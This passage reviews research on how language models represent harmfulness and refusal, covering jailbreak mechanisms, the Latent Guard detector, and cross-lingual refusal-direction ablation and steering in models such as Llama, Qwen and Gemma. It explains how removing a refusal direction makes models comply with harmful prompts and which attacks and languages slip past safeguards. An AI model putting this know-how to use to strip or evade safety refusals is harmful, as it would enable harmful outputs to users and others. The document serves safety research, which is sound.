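Harmfulness may not have a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for categories of harmful request in the labelled dataset CatQA. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The corresponding average for the refusal directions was 0.89.

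The differences affected the reply-inversion task. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests from the hate, harassment and violence category and subtracted harmfulness directions from different sources. The directions from the same category and from adult content each changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases, compared with 32% for the direction from political campaigning and 52% for the average direction over all categories. An average harmfulness direction can therefore work poorly for a particular kind of harm, even in the language it came from.

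### What jailbreaks suppress

If the two signals are separate, a jailbreak could work by suppressing either one. Zhao and colleagues measured both margins for three kinds of successful jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewording, and prompt templates, which are prewritten texts where an attacker inserts a request. Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal margin negative, but the harmfulness margin sometimes stayed high. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness margin negative as well.

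In the suffix experiment by Arditi and colleagues, the drop along the refusal direction may therefore mean only that the model is going to answer the request, not that it represents the request as harmless.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B. Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active, while disguising a request as code suppressed both. Rewriting the request suppressed the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active. Those rewritten prompts still succeeded, which a simple account of refusal would not predict.

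They also measured activations during the reply. For the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals became strong again while the model was producing harmful text, which suggests that it represented the harm, but too late to refuse. Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate the two directions together on harmful requests, in both the prompt and the reply. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The training also included ordinary refusal examples, so linking the directions may not account for all of the improvement.

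### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. It averages a prompt's harmfulness margin over all layers and classifies the prompt as harmful if the average is positive. It needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the reference averages, and it adds almost no computation because the model already processes the prompt.

They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. They tested both only on prompts where the chat model had already made a mistake. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard 3's second, in per cent.

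| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Prompt template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful, but answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless, but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. Its largest gains were on persuasion prompts, few of which Llama Guard 3 caught. Latent Guard still missed between a quarter and more than half of these prompts, and the harmfulness signal itself sometimes disappears in this category. Latent Guard's largest loss was on prompt templates in Qwen2, where it caught barely half.

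The detector also kept working after Zhao and colleagues trained the models to comply with harmful requests. The models began to answer harmful prompts that were not in that training data, but the harmfulness margins of those prompts hardly changed. This is further evidence that the harmfulness and refusal signals can change separately, although it covers only one narrow kind of training.

Latent Guard did much worse on material unlike its examples. On the sexual content in an OpenAI moderation dataset, it caught 21.5% with Qwen2 and 27.1% with Llama 3, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. Adding about 50 examples of the same kind raised those figures to 94.1% and 93.3%. With Llama 2, it caught 82.3% without any such examples. Zhao and colleagues connect this to Llama 2's harmfulness directions, which are more alike across categories. But on ToxicChat, another moderation dataset, the Llama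 2 version correctly classified only 35.3% of the safe messages, so it may simply label more text as harmful.

### Harm, or the look of a harmful prompt

Because such detectors depend on examples, they may partly learn how harmful prompts are usually written. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined this by training classifiers on activations from several model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, one classifier was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from its own training collections, but it recognised only 41.7% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench.

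They then replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocent and kept the sentence structure. A Llama 3.1 8B classifier that had scored 99.5% on the original AdvBench prompts and ordinary requests classified only 20.6% of the altered prompts as harmless. When they reworded the same innocent prompts, it classified 96.0% as harmless. The classifiers also misclassified 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions as harmful, so the classifiers relied on alarming words as well as phrasing.

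These results don't refute Latent Guard, because the classifiers mostly used the last token of the prompt in the last layer, while Latent Guard averages over all layers at the end of the instruction. Latent Guard also correctly classified as harmless most of the XSTest questions that the chat models had wrongly refused, though Zhao and colleagues had other XSTest questions in their pool of harmless examples, which may have helped. Still, both methods are trained on datasets such as AdvBench and Alpaca, which differ in style as well as in harm.

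Another problem is that *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* takes the harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction, which may be a noun in one prompt and a question mark in another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the identity of this token explained the scores along a harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs. After the scores were centred within each last token, models with the same training still agreed fairly closely (a corrected correlation of 0.74), so the scores probably reflect more than the token. Even so, a study that uses this position should check that its harmful and harmless prompts end in similar ways.

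### How separate the signals are

Later studies mostly support the distinction but find that its strength depends on the layer and the token. Chua and colleagues found the two directions in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. There, the harmfulness direction from the prompt stayed aligned with a harmfulness direction from the reply, and the same held for refusal. This makes it unlikely that the low cosine similarity between harmfulness and refusal comes only from measuring them at different tokens.

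The harmfulness direction that made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless prompts came from the middle layers. In Llama 3.1, the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap in those layers. If they also overlap in Llama 3, the refusal direction may account for some of that effect.

Reblitz-Richardson extends the finding to GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, where the harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from a later token had a cosine of 0.16. When both directions were taken at the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977, because both came from much the same contrast between prompts. Readers therefore need to know which token a "refusal direction" comes from to interpret it. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, also found weak alignment between harmfulness and refusal in three models over longer conversations, but they used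 a stand-in for the refusal direction, computed from successful and failed attacks.

Harmfulness can influence refusal even though the two signals are separate. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the size of this influence using pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. Copying activations from one request's run into the other's changed the refusal score. Copying only the part along the harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of that change in OLMo 3 7B, 38% in Qwen2.5 7B and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. The samples were small, with 42 pairs for OLMo and 19 for Qwen, and the experiment measured an internal score rather than actual refusals. Still, the results fit the idea that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal and has more influence in some models than in others. That would also explain why adding the harmfulness direction worked much better in Llama 3 than in Qwen2.

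Zhao and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not compare languages. If the separation holds in other languages, a model that answers harmful requests in Yoruba may need a stronger link from harmfulness to refusal, not more training on what is harmful. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports such a separation in one multilingual model. English and several Indic languages had similar harmfulness directions (cosine about 0.90), and the change that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to them. Aziz and colleagues have since measured harmfulness scores and refusals side by side in low-resource languages.

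## The fourteen-language test of a shared refusal direction

In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Wang and colleagues applied the method of Arditi and colleagues to fourteen languages to find out whether a model has one refusal direction for all its languages or a different one for each. They considered two hypotheses. The English-centric hypothesis is that a direction learned from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. The broader universality hypothesis is that the directions from all the languages a model can handle are roughly equivalent.

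They conclude that the refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages, those in which the model already refuses harmful requests reliably. Their experiments removing the direction support this well. They have weaker evidence for their explanation of why the same models refuse less outside English, and some of their own measurements count against it.

### PolyRefuse and the unsteered models

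Wang and colleagues built the study's dataset, PolyRefuse, from harmful and harmless English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used. They translated the prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate, and the fourteen languages use seven writing systems. Because every language has the same prompts, differences in refusal rates can't come from differences in topic, although they can come from the translation.

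Wang and colleagues computed candidate directions in each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They chose one by its effect on refusal, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and tested it on another 572 harmful prompts. They translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard, an open moderation classifier, to label each one as a refusal or as compliance.

This table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered without any steering.

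| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
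| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues treat every language except Yoruba as "safety-aligned", without giving a numerical cut-off. They highlight compliance rates above 10%, but using 10% as the cut-off would exclude ten of the fourteen languages on Qwen, including German, Chinese and Thai.

The exact rates also depend on the judge. Aziz and colleagues later ran the same three models on an extended PolyRefuse with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Gemma failed to refuse 33.4% of the harmful Yoruba prompts, compared with 56.6% in the table, and Llama failed to refuse 49.5% of the Korean ones, compared with 29.2%. Of the fourteen languages, Yoruba still had the highest rate of failed refusals in every model.

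A reply that counts as compliance isn't always harmful. For example, with the English direction removed, Gemma accepted a Korean request for a demeaning social media campaign but designed one with a positive message. Wang and colleagues say such replies are a fairly small share of the total.

### Removing a direction from another language

The first experiment tested the English-centric hypothesis on models of several sizes from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance substantially in all the safety-aligned languages, even in models that had refused well in most of them, such as Gemma 2 9B.

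To test the universality hypothesis, Wang and colleagues took directions from German, Chinese and Thai and removed each from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. With each source language, compliance approached or exceeded 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. German, Chinese and Thai belong to different families and use different scripts, so a shared vocabulary or alphabet is unlikely to explain the result. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The unmodified Llama answers 29.2% of harmful Korean prompts, so a language can apparently supply a good direction even if the model's refusals in it are far from reliable.

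The Yoruba results are harder to interpret. Llama already answered 82.9% of the harmful Yoruba prompts, so there were few refusals to remove. Gemma's results are more informative because it refused 43% of the prompts. Removing the English direction cut that rate to 13%, so most of Gemma's refusals in Yoruba depended on that direction.

Removal could also raise compliance by damaging the model, since WildGuard might not count a garbled reply as a refusal. Wang and colleagues checked for damage in English with Llama. Removing the English direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 99% to 2%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing two other candidate directions lowered the MMLU score further, to 65.8 and 66.0, but left refusals at 100% and 55%. The drop in refusals therefore doesn't come from a general loss of ability, at least in English.

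That check has two gaps. The paper's table labels the two comparison directions random, but both are difference-in-means directions from other layers or positions, and a truly random direction would be a cleaner control. Wang and colleagues also report no tests of general ability in the other languages. But Gemma's sample replies in German, French and several other languages are coherent, so widespread garbling is unlikely for Gemma in those languages.

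### Adding a direction

Wang and colleagues also added directions from English, German and Thai, which should make refusals more frequent. Compliance fell to zero or nearly zero in most languages for all three models. The effect was again weaker in Yoruba, where adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%. The German and Thai directions also left Gemma's compliance higher in Yoruba than in the other languages.

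The paper's explanation is that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language where the concept of safety alignment does not exist. That is too strong for Gemma, which refuses about four in ten harmful Yoruba prompts without steering, and whose compliance could be raised or lowered by about 30 percentage points. A more cautious reading is that the English direction works in Yoruba but has less effect. The experiments do not show whether stronger steering would have closed the gap.

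Wang and colleagues used harmless prompts to compute the directions, but they report the results of addition only for harmful prompts. A model that refused every request would also have a compliance rate of zero on these prompts. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, and adding a direction raises both figures to 100%. Compliance with harmful prompts improves from 5% to 0%, but selectivity, the difference between the two refusal rates, falls from 93 percentage points to 0.

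Adding the direction could also make models refuse harmless requests in other languages. Arditi and colleagues had found that it made models refuse most harmless requests in English, and there is no obvious reason for German or Thai to be different. The addition experiments therefore show that a direction from one language can control refusal in another, but not that it helps the model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues later measured this selectivity by testing 500 harmless prompts in each language.

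### Nearly parallel directions

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the geometry of the activations. They compared each source language's refusal direction with the difference-in-means directions of the other languages, at every layer and at each template marker after the instruction. The cosine similarity was consistently high at the layer and marker where they had found the source direction, so the directions were nearly parallel there. Nearly parallel directions would be expected if an activation were the sum of a concept part and a language part.

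The paper also plots the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. An arrow in each plot represents one language's refusal direction. The arrows look parallel, but according to a footnote they are illustrative and not drawn strictly from the centres of the groups, so the cosine similarities are better evidence.

The directions could be similar across languages without a shared representation of refusal, because the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in style, and translation can carry that difference into every language's direction. The removal experiments are stronger evidence of a shared representation, since removing a direction that captured only style should not end refusal in other languages.

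The similarity may not extend to Yoruba in every model, either. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports that the Yoruba refusal direction in Qwen2.5 14B differs substantially from the English one.

### The separation account and the silhouette score

If the directions are parallel, something else must explain why models answer more harmful prompts in other languages than in English. Wang and colleagues propose that harmful and harmless prompts are less well separated in those languages, which weakens the signal for refusal. In their plots, the harmful prompts that a model answered lay between the harmful prompts it refused and the harmless ones.

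They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987 to judge how well data fall into groups. For one activation, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The result is close to 1 if the activation is much nearer to its own group, 0 if it is equally near to both, and negative if it is nearer to the other group. A language's score is the average over all its activations.

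For example, suppose two harmless prompts lie at 0 and 2 on a line and two harmful ones lie at 4 and 6. For the prompt at 4, a is 2 and b is 3, which gives a silhouette of 0.33. For the prompt at 6, a is 2 and b is 5, which gives 0.6. The harmless prompts have the same two silhouettes, so the average is about 0.47. Both harmful prompts lie above both harmless ones, so the AUC is 1 even though the average silhouette is moderate.

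The next table gives silhouette scores for five of the languages, with compliance rates in brackets. If poor separation explains why a model fails to refuse, languages with lower scores should have higher compliance rates.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 (1.9%) | 0.389 (9.6%) | 0.306 (0.4%) |
| German | 0.218 (3.5%) | 0.241 (13.5%) | 0.288 (1.4%) |
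| Chinese | 0.227 (11.9%) | 0.196 (14.9%) | 0.283 (3.1%) |
| Thai | 0.241 (10.0%) | 0.214 (21.0%) | 0.276 (4.5%) |
| Yoruba | 0.317 (82.9%) | 0.288 (74.0%) | 0.230 (56.6%) |

English has the highest separation score in all three models. Gemma fits the account well, since Yoruba has its lowest separation score and its highest compliance rate. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-highest separation score, even though both models answer most harmful prompts in Yoruba. Llama separates the two kinds of prompt better in Yoruba (0.317) than in German (0.218), but it answers 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

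The paper also gives scores for Japanese, Korean and Russian. Across the eight languages, the rank correlation between high separation and low compliance is about 0.8 in Gemma but only 0.2 in Qwen. Korean is another exception, along with Yoruba. Llama's score for Korean is 0.253, higher than its score for German, yet Llama answers more than eight times as many harmful prompts in Korean as in German.

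Wang and colleagues reply that Yoruba's harmful activations are compact but poorly separated from the harmless ones, which produces a moderate silhouette score even though the model is unsafe in Yoruba. This is possible because the score is a ratio, so halving every distance leaves it unchanged. If we halve every position in the example, the prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the average silhouette is still 0.47, but the gap between the group averages shrinks from 4 to 2. If the model refuses only prompts at 4 or above, it refuses both harmful prompts before the change and neither after it.

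The reply may be right, but it weakens the rest of the evidence. If compactness can give Yoruba a higher silhouette score than German, then the score doesn't reliably measure the kind of separation that matters for refusal, and the lower scores outside English are weaker evidence of why models fail in those languages. Reporting the gap between the groups and the spread within them separately would have been more informative. The anomaly may also be specific to certain models, because Ivanova found a silhouette score of only 0.085 for Yoruba in Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 0.356 for English.

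### Whether poor separation is a cause

Even a close match between separation and compliance wouldn't show that poor separation causes the failures, because poor separation could itself result from the model being about to answer. Wang and colleagues measured separation at the template markers, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last marker group mainly by whether the model is going to refuse. A harmful prompt that the model is about to answer should therefore lie closer to the harmless prompts there, even if the model represents it as harmful.

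Wang and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they cite Zhao and colleagues and say their own analysis concerns what happens after the model identifies harm. Aziz and colleagues later found that models can separate harmful from harmless prompts in a language and still fail to refuse the harmful ones, so they disputed that poor separation is a full explanation.

For each language, Wang and colleagues also computed what they call a jailbreak vector, which is the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answered minus the average for harmful prompts that it refused. Subtracting this vector from the activations of answered prompts turned most of the answers into refusals. In Llama, compliance on these prompts fell from 100% to 0% in German, Russian and Thai, and to 21.3% in Korean. Adding the vector to the activations of refused prompts raised compliance to between 21.4%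 in Chinese and 100% in Russian.

Some of these figures probably come from very few prompts. Llama in German had only about 20 answered prompts if they came from the test set. Yoruba is missing from the results. The experiment shows that activations near the template markers control the outcome, but both groups of prompts are harmful, so the vector mainly captures the difference between refusing and answering. This is close to what Zhao and colleagues call the refusal direction, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model fails to recognise harm.

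### Which prompts shaped the directions

Before computing any directions, Wang and colleagues discarded the harmful prompts that the model did not tend to refuse. They decided this with a refusal score based on the first token of the reply. If P is the total probability of the tokens that typically begin a refusal, then:

refusal score = log P − log(1 − P)

A prompt with P = 0.8 scores about 1.39 and stays in the data, while one with P = 0.3 scores about −0.85 and drops out. Refusals typically start with different tokens in different languages, so Wang and colleagues compiled a list for each language and model. Llama's lists for Yoruba and English both contain only "I", which suggests that its refusals of Yoruba prompts often began in English.

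The filter makes sense for finding a refusal direction, but it excludes the harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, and those prompts make up the safety gap. Parallel directions therefore show that when a model refuses, it does so in a similar way in different languages. They provide little evidence about what happens inside the model when it answers a harmful prompt in Korean or Yoruba. The paper doesn't report how many prompts passed the filter in each language, which would matter most for Yoruba.

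The filter doesn't undermine the removal results, because the test set contained the same 572 prompts in every language, including those the model answered without steering.

### What translation may change

Wang and colleagues checked the translations by translating the harmful test prompts back into English and using a sentence-comparison model to measure how close they were in meaning to the originals. On a scale where 100 means identical, Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4, the lowest score reported. Aziz and colleagues ran a similar check and got 91.8 for the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 96.4 for Dutch. The two studies may have used different comparison models, but the difference in their scores makes it hard to say how much worse the Yoruba translations are.

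Aziz and colleagues point out that even a high score doesn't show whether a translation is natural, or whether people in another culture would see the same harm in it. A prompt can sound unnatural to a native speaker and still return to the original English when translated back. Translation can also change the form of a request. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an English command becomes an infinitive phrase in German and a statement in Korean.

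A model might answer such a prompt because the wording no longer reads as a clear request for something harmful. Replies are also translated, so a mistranslated refusal could be counted as compliance. These errors could distort the baseline rates more than the removal results, because the prompts are the same before and after the intervention and compliance in most languages rises from a low level to around 90%.

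### How far the universality claim reaches

Wang and colleagues write that transfer appears to be independent of a language's resource level. In a footnote, they describe Polish, Thai and Yoruba as mid- and low-resource languages. Ivanova argues that only Yoruba is clearly low-resource. On a commonly used scale from 0 to 5 (most resources), she lists Polish at 4, Thai at 3 and Yoruba at 2. The claim about low-resource languages therefore depends on Yoruba alone, where transfer worked least well.

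Yoruba may also be unrepresentative of low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues found that unsteered Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba prompts, compared with 5.4% to 11.6% in five other low-resource languages. If many of Qwen's refusals in Yoruba have little to do with harm, the Yoruba results may not generalise to other languages.

The paper's title limits the claim to safety-aligned languages, which fits the evidence better than the statement about resource level. The refusal direction that Wang and colleagues derived from Yoruba transferred poorly to most of the other languages, although it did somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba. With only one such language, they could not tell whether the poor transfer was due to Yoruba itself or to the model's low rate of refusal in it. Ivanova studied this question using Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

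## Directions taken from languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only language in the fourteen-language study in which the models mostly failed to refuse. Ivanova therefore repeated the PolyRefuse procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Ivanova concluded that directions from languages in which the model hardly ever refuses do not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. In the paper's figures, these directions do work less well than the English one, but one of them still has a sizeable effect, and the weakness of the others has several possible explanations.

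### Three more languages

Belarusian is closely related to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in the Russian republic of Bashkortostan, and Tajik is close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic. Without steering, Qwen answered 24.7% of the harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English and 61.5% in Yoruba.

Ivanova calls English safety-aligned, Belarusian partially aligned, and Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba strongly misaligned. The label for Belarusian is reasonable given the compliance rates, but Ivanova also justifies it by how closely Belarusian resembled English in the transfer experiments. The conclusion that transfer follows alignment is therefore partly circular.

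Belarusian is also a doubtful example of a low-resource language. Ivanova rates it 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, the same as Thai, which the paper doesn't classify as clearly low-resource. Bashkir and Tajik are both rated 1, below Yoruba.

### Adding the English direction

When Ivanova added the English refusal direction, compliance with harmful prompts fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. The fall was largest in Tajik, at 49 percentage points, and the added direction eliminated about 53% of the compliance in both Tajik and Bashkir. Ivanova describes the effect as weakest in Tajik, which is true in the sense that compliance remained highest there.

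So the English direction strongly influences refusal even in languages where Qwen almost never refuses without steering. The paper doesn't report whether a larger multiple of the direction would have raised refusals further. It also gives no refusal rates for harmless prompts, so these figures, like the corresponding ones from Wang and colleagues, show that the direction can control refusal but not whether its effect is selective for harmful prompts.

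### Correcting for refusals that were already missing

The effect of removing a direction is harder to interpret in these languages because removal can only eliminate existing refusals. Qwen refused 8% of the harmful Tajik prompts, so removing even a perfect refusal direction could raise compliance by only 8 percentage points, compared with 95 in English. A Tajik compliance rate of 92% after removal would be no higher than the rate before.

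Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change by the largest increase that was possible:

corrected effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A value of 1 means that removal eliminated every remaining refusal, and 0 means that the refusal rate did not change. When Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction while Qwen answered Bashkir prompts, compliance went from 0.879 to 0.722:

(0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121 ≈ −1.30

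The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with for every pair of languages, with the corrected effect in brackets. Rounding may change the last digit.

| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
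| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.56) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.25) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |

The correction magnifies small changes when the model refuses few prompts. Qwen refused about 69 of the 572 harmful test prompts in Bashkir and about 46 in Tajik, so a handful of replies can change the result. With the Tajik direction applied, the 95% confidence interval for Bashkir compliance runs from 86.0% to 91.3%. If we treat the baseline as exact, that interval corresponds to a corrected effect between −0.16 and 0.28. The reported value of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence that the direction has no effect in Bashkir.

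Negative values are magnified even more. The corrected effect cannot exceed 1, but in Bashkir it could in principle fall below −7. The value of −1.30 means only that Qwen stopped answering about 18% of the Bashkir prompts it had answered before.

### Whether these directions work on any target

Ivanova writes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions are not effective for any target once one allows for the missing refusals. The Tajik direction's effect on Belarusian contradicts this:

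(0.719 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.472 / 0.753 ≈ 0.63

Removing the Tajik direction eliminated almost two thirds of the refusals in Belarusian. Qwen refused about 430 of the Belarusian prompts before the removal, so the result is not due to small numbers, and the confidence interval for compliance afterwards (68.2% to 75.5%) is far above the baseline of 24.7%. Removing it also raised compliance in English from 4.9% to 33.2%. Removing the Bashkir direction had a smaller but still clear effect on Belarusian, raising compliance to 43.9%.

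The paper reports no comparison with random directions, so we can't tell from its figures whether these effects are specific to refusal. Refusals could also fall because removing a direction damages the model. When Wang and colleagues removed one of their comparison directions from Llama 3.1 8B, refusals fell by almost half, but the score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, also fell from 52.4 to 32.8. Removing the Tajik direction might reduce refusals partly in this way. But not every direction has this effect, since removing the Bashkir one left English compliance almost unchanged.

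The paper is also wrong to treat the Bashkir direction as having no measurable effect on Bashkir. Compliance was expected to rise but fell by nearly 16 percentage points, and the confidence interval (68.4% to 76.1%) excludes the baseline.

One possible reason is that Bashkir prompts have negative scores along the direction. Removal would then raise the scores to 0, which is similar to adding the direction and could cause more refusals even if the direction does control refusal. Another possibility is that removal made the replies worse and the classifier, WildGuard, labelled confused replies as refusals. Ivanova reports neither the scores nor samples of the replies, so it isn't possible to choose between these explanations.

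### What the asymmetry shows

It is safest to compare the effects of removing different directions on prompts in the same target language, because the baseline is then the same and needs no correction. In all four target languages, removing the English direction raised compliance most, followed by the Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir directions, although the Belarusian and Tajik directions were almost tied on Bashkir prompts. This is good evidence that directions from some languages worked better than those from others in this model.

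The evidence is weaker for a general rule that directions transfer from well-aligned languages to misaligned ones but not back. The rule fits the pairs that include English. For example, the English direction has a corrected effect of 0.89 in Tajik, and the Tajik direction has an effect of 0.30 in English. But in two pairs that include Belarusian, the misaligned language's direction has the larger effect. The Tajik direction has an effect of 0.63 in Belarusian, compared with 0.56 for the Belarusian direction in Tajik. The Bashkir direction has an effect of 0.25 in Belarusian, compared with 0.13 for the Belarusian direction in Bashkir.

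The compliance rate of a source language also doesn't fully predict how well its direction works. Qwen refuses less often in Tajik than in Bashkir, yet the Tajik direction works better on every target. The source languages rank in the same order by direction quality as by silhouette score (0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir). With only four languages, that match could easily be a coincidence.

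Removing the English direction from Qwen eliminated 81% of its few refusals in Bashkir and 89% of those in Tajik, so most of these refusals depend on something the English direction captures. The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts apparently missed it, possibly because the method used to find them failed. The asymmetry therefore doesn't show that Qwen has no shared refusal mechanism in these languages.

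### Alignment at different layers

One possible cause is the choice of layer. Ivanova found the English and Belarusian directions at layer 30, where they are closely aligned. The Bashkir direction at that layer is almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. But when Ivanova compared directions across all layers, the similarity for Bashkir peaked around layers 35 to 40. Tajik had a weaker peak around layers 20 to 25.

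The paper doesn't clearly state which layers supplied the Bashkir and Tajik directions in the removal experiments. If both came from layer 30, removing them may have had weak effects only because that was the wrong layer to take them from. Removing a Bashkir direction taken from layers 35 to 40 on the same prompts would test this, but Ivanova reports no such experiment.

If removing such a late direction reduced refusals, the reason might only be that the model stopped producing the word that begins a refusal, such as "I". Arditi and colleagues' original method excluded the last fifth of a model's layers because directions there can lie close to those for particular output words. If Ivanova's search kept this rule, it may have excluded some of the layers where Bashkir aligns best with English.

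The best layer can also change with the choice of prompts, even in one language. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained classifiers on English activations from Qwen2.5 7B. Layer 13 was the most accurate for separating AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, but layer 23 was the most accurate for XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts have similar wording. The different peak in Bashkir might therefore reflect how the translated harmful and harmless prompts differ, as well as how Qwen processes the language.

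### Finding refusal in a language with few refusals

If a model answers nearly all harmful and harmless prompts in a language, the difference between its average activations on the two sets can contain little information about refusal, which makes it hard to extract a refusal direction from them.

Suppose that the activation at a template marker has two perpendicular parts, one that is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 otherwise, and one that is 1 if the model is about to refuse and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the model refuses no harmless prompts. In English, where the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts is (1, 0.95), which has a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the refusal part. In Bashkir, where it refuses 12%, the difference is (1, 0.12) and the similarity is 0.12, so the direction would almost entirely represent harmfulness.

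This can't be the whole explanation. In the example, the English and Bashkir directions share the harmfulness part, so their cosine similarity is still 0.80, but Ivanova found almost no similarity at layer 30. Either the harmfulness part is also weak or different in Bashkir at that layer, or something else dominates the average.

The direction may also reflect differences in style between the harmful and harmless prompts. Balani and Panda found that prompt length alone distinguished samples from AdvBench and Alpaca, two of PolyRefuse's sources, better than chance (AUC 0.688). In languages where refusal contributes little to the direction, such differences make up more of it.

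Wang and colleagues used a filter to discard harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. In the example, this filter would restore the missing refusal part, but it leaves very little data in a language like Tajik. The extended PolyRefuse that Aziz and colleagues describe has 260 harmful training prompts in each language. If Ivanova's training set was the same size and Qwen refused its prompts at the same rate as the test prompts, about 31 would remain in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik, far fewer than the 128 that the procedure requires. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an average over 21 prompts has about 2.5 times the error of one over 128.

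Even fewer prompts would be available for validation, the step that selects among the candidate directions. Aziz and colleagues list 39 harmful validation prompts per language, of which Qwen might refuse five in Bashkir and three in Tajik. With so few refusals to reduce, a poor candidate could be selected by chance.

Even deciding which prompts count as refused is difficult. Wang and colleagues built the filter's lists of refusal tokens from the opening tokens that distinguished replies to harmful prompts from replies to harmless ones. In a language where the model answers 92% of harmful prompts, these tokens could mark the start of an answer instead of a refusal. If so, the filter would keep the wrong prompts, and the selection step would favour directions that control the wrong behaviour.

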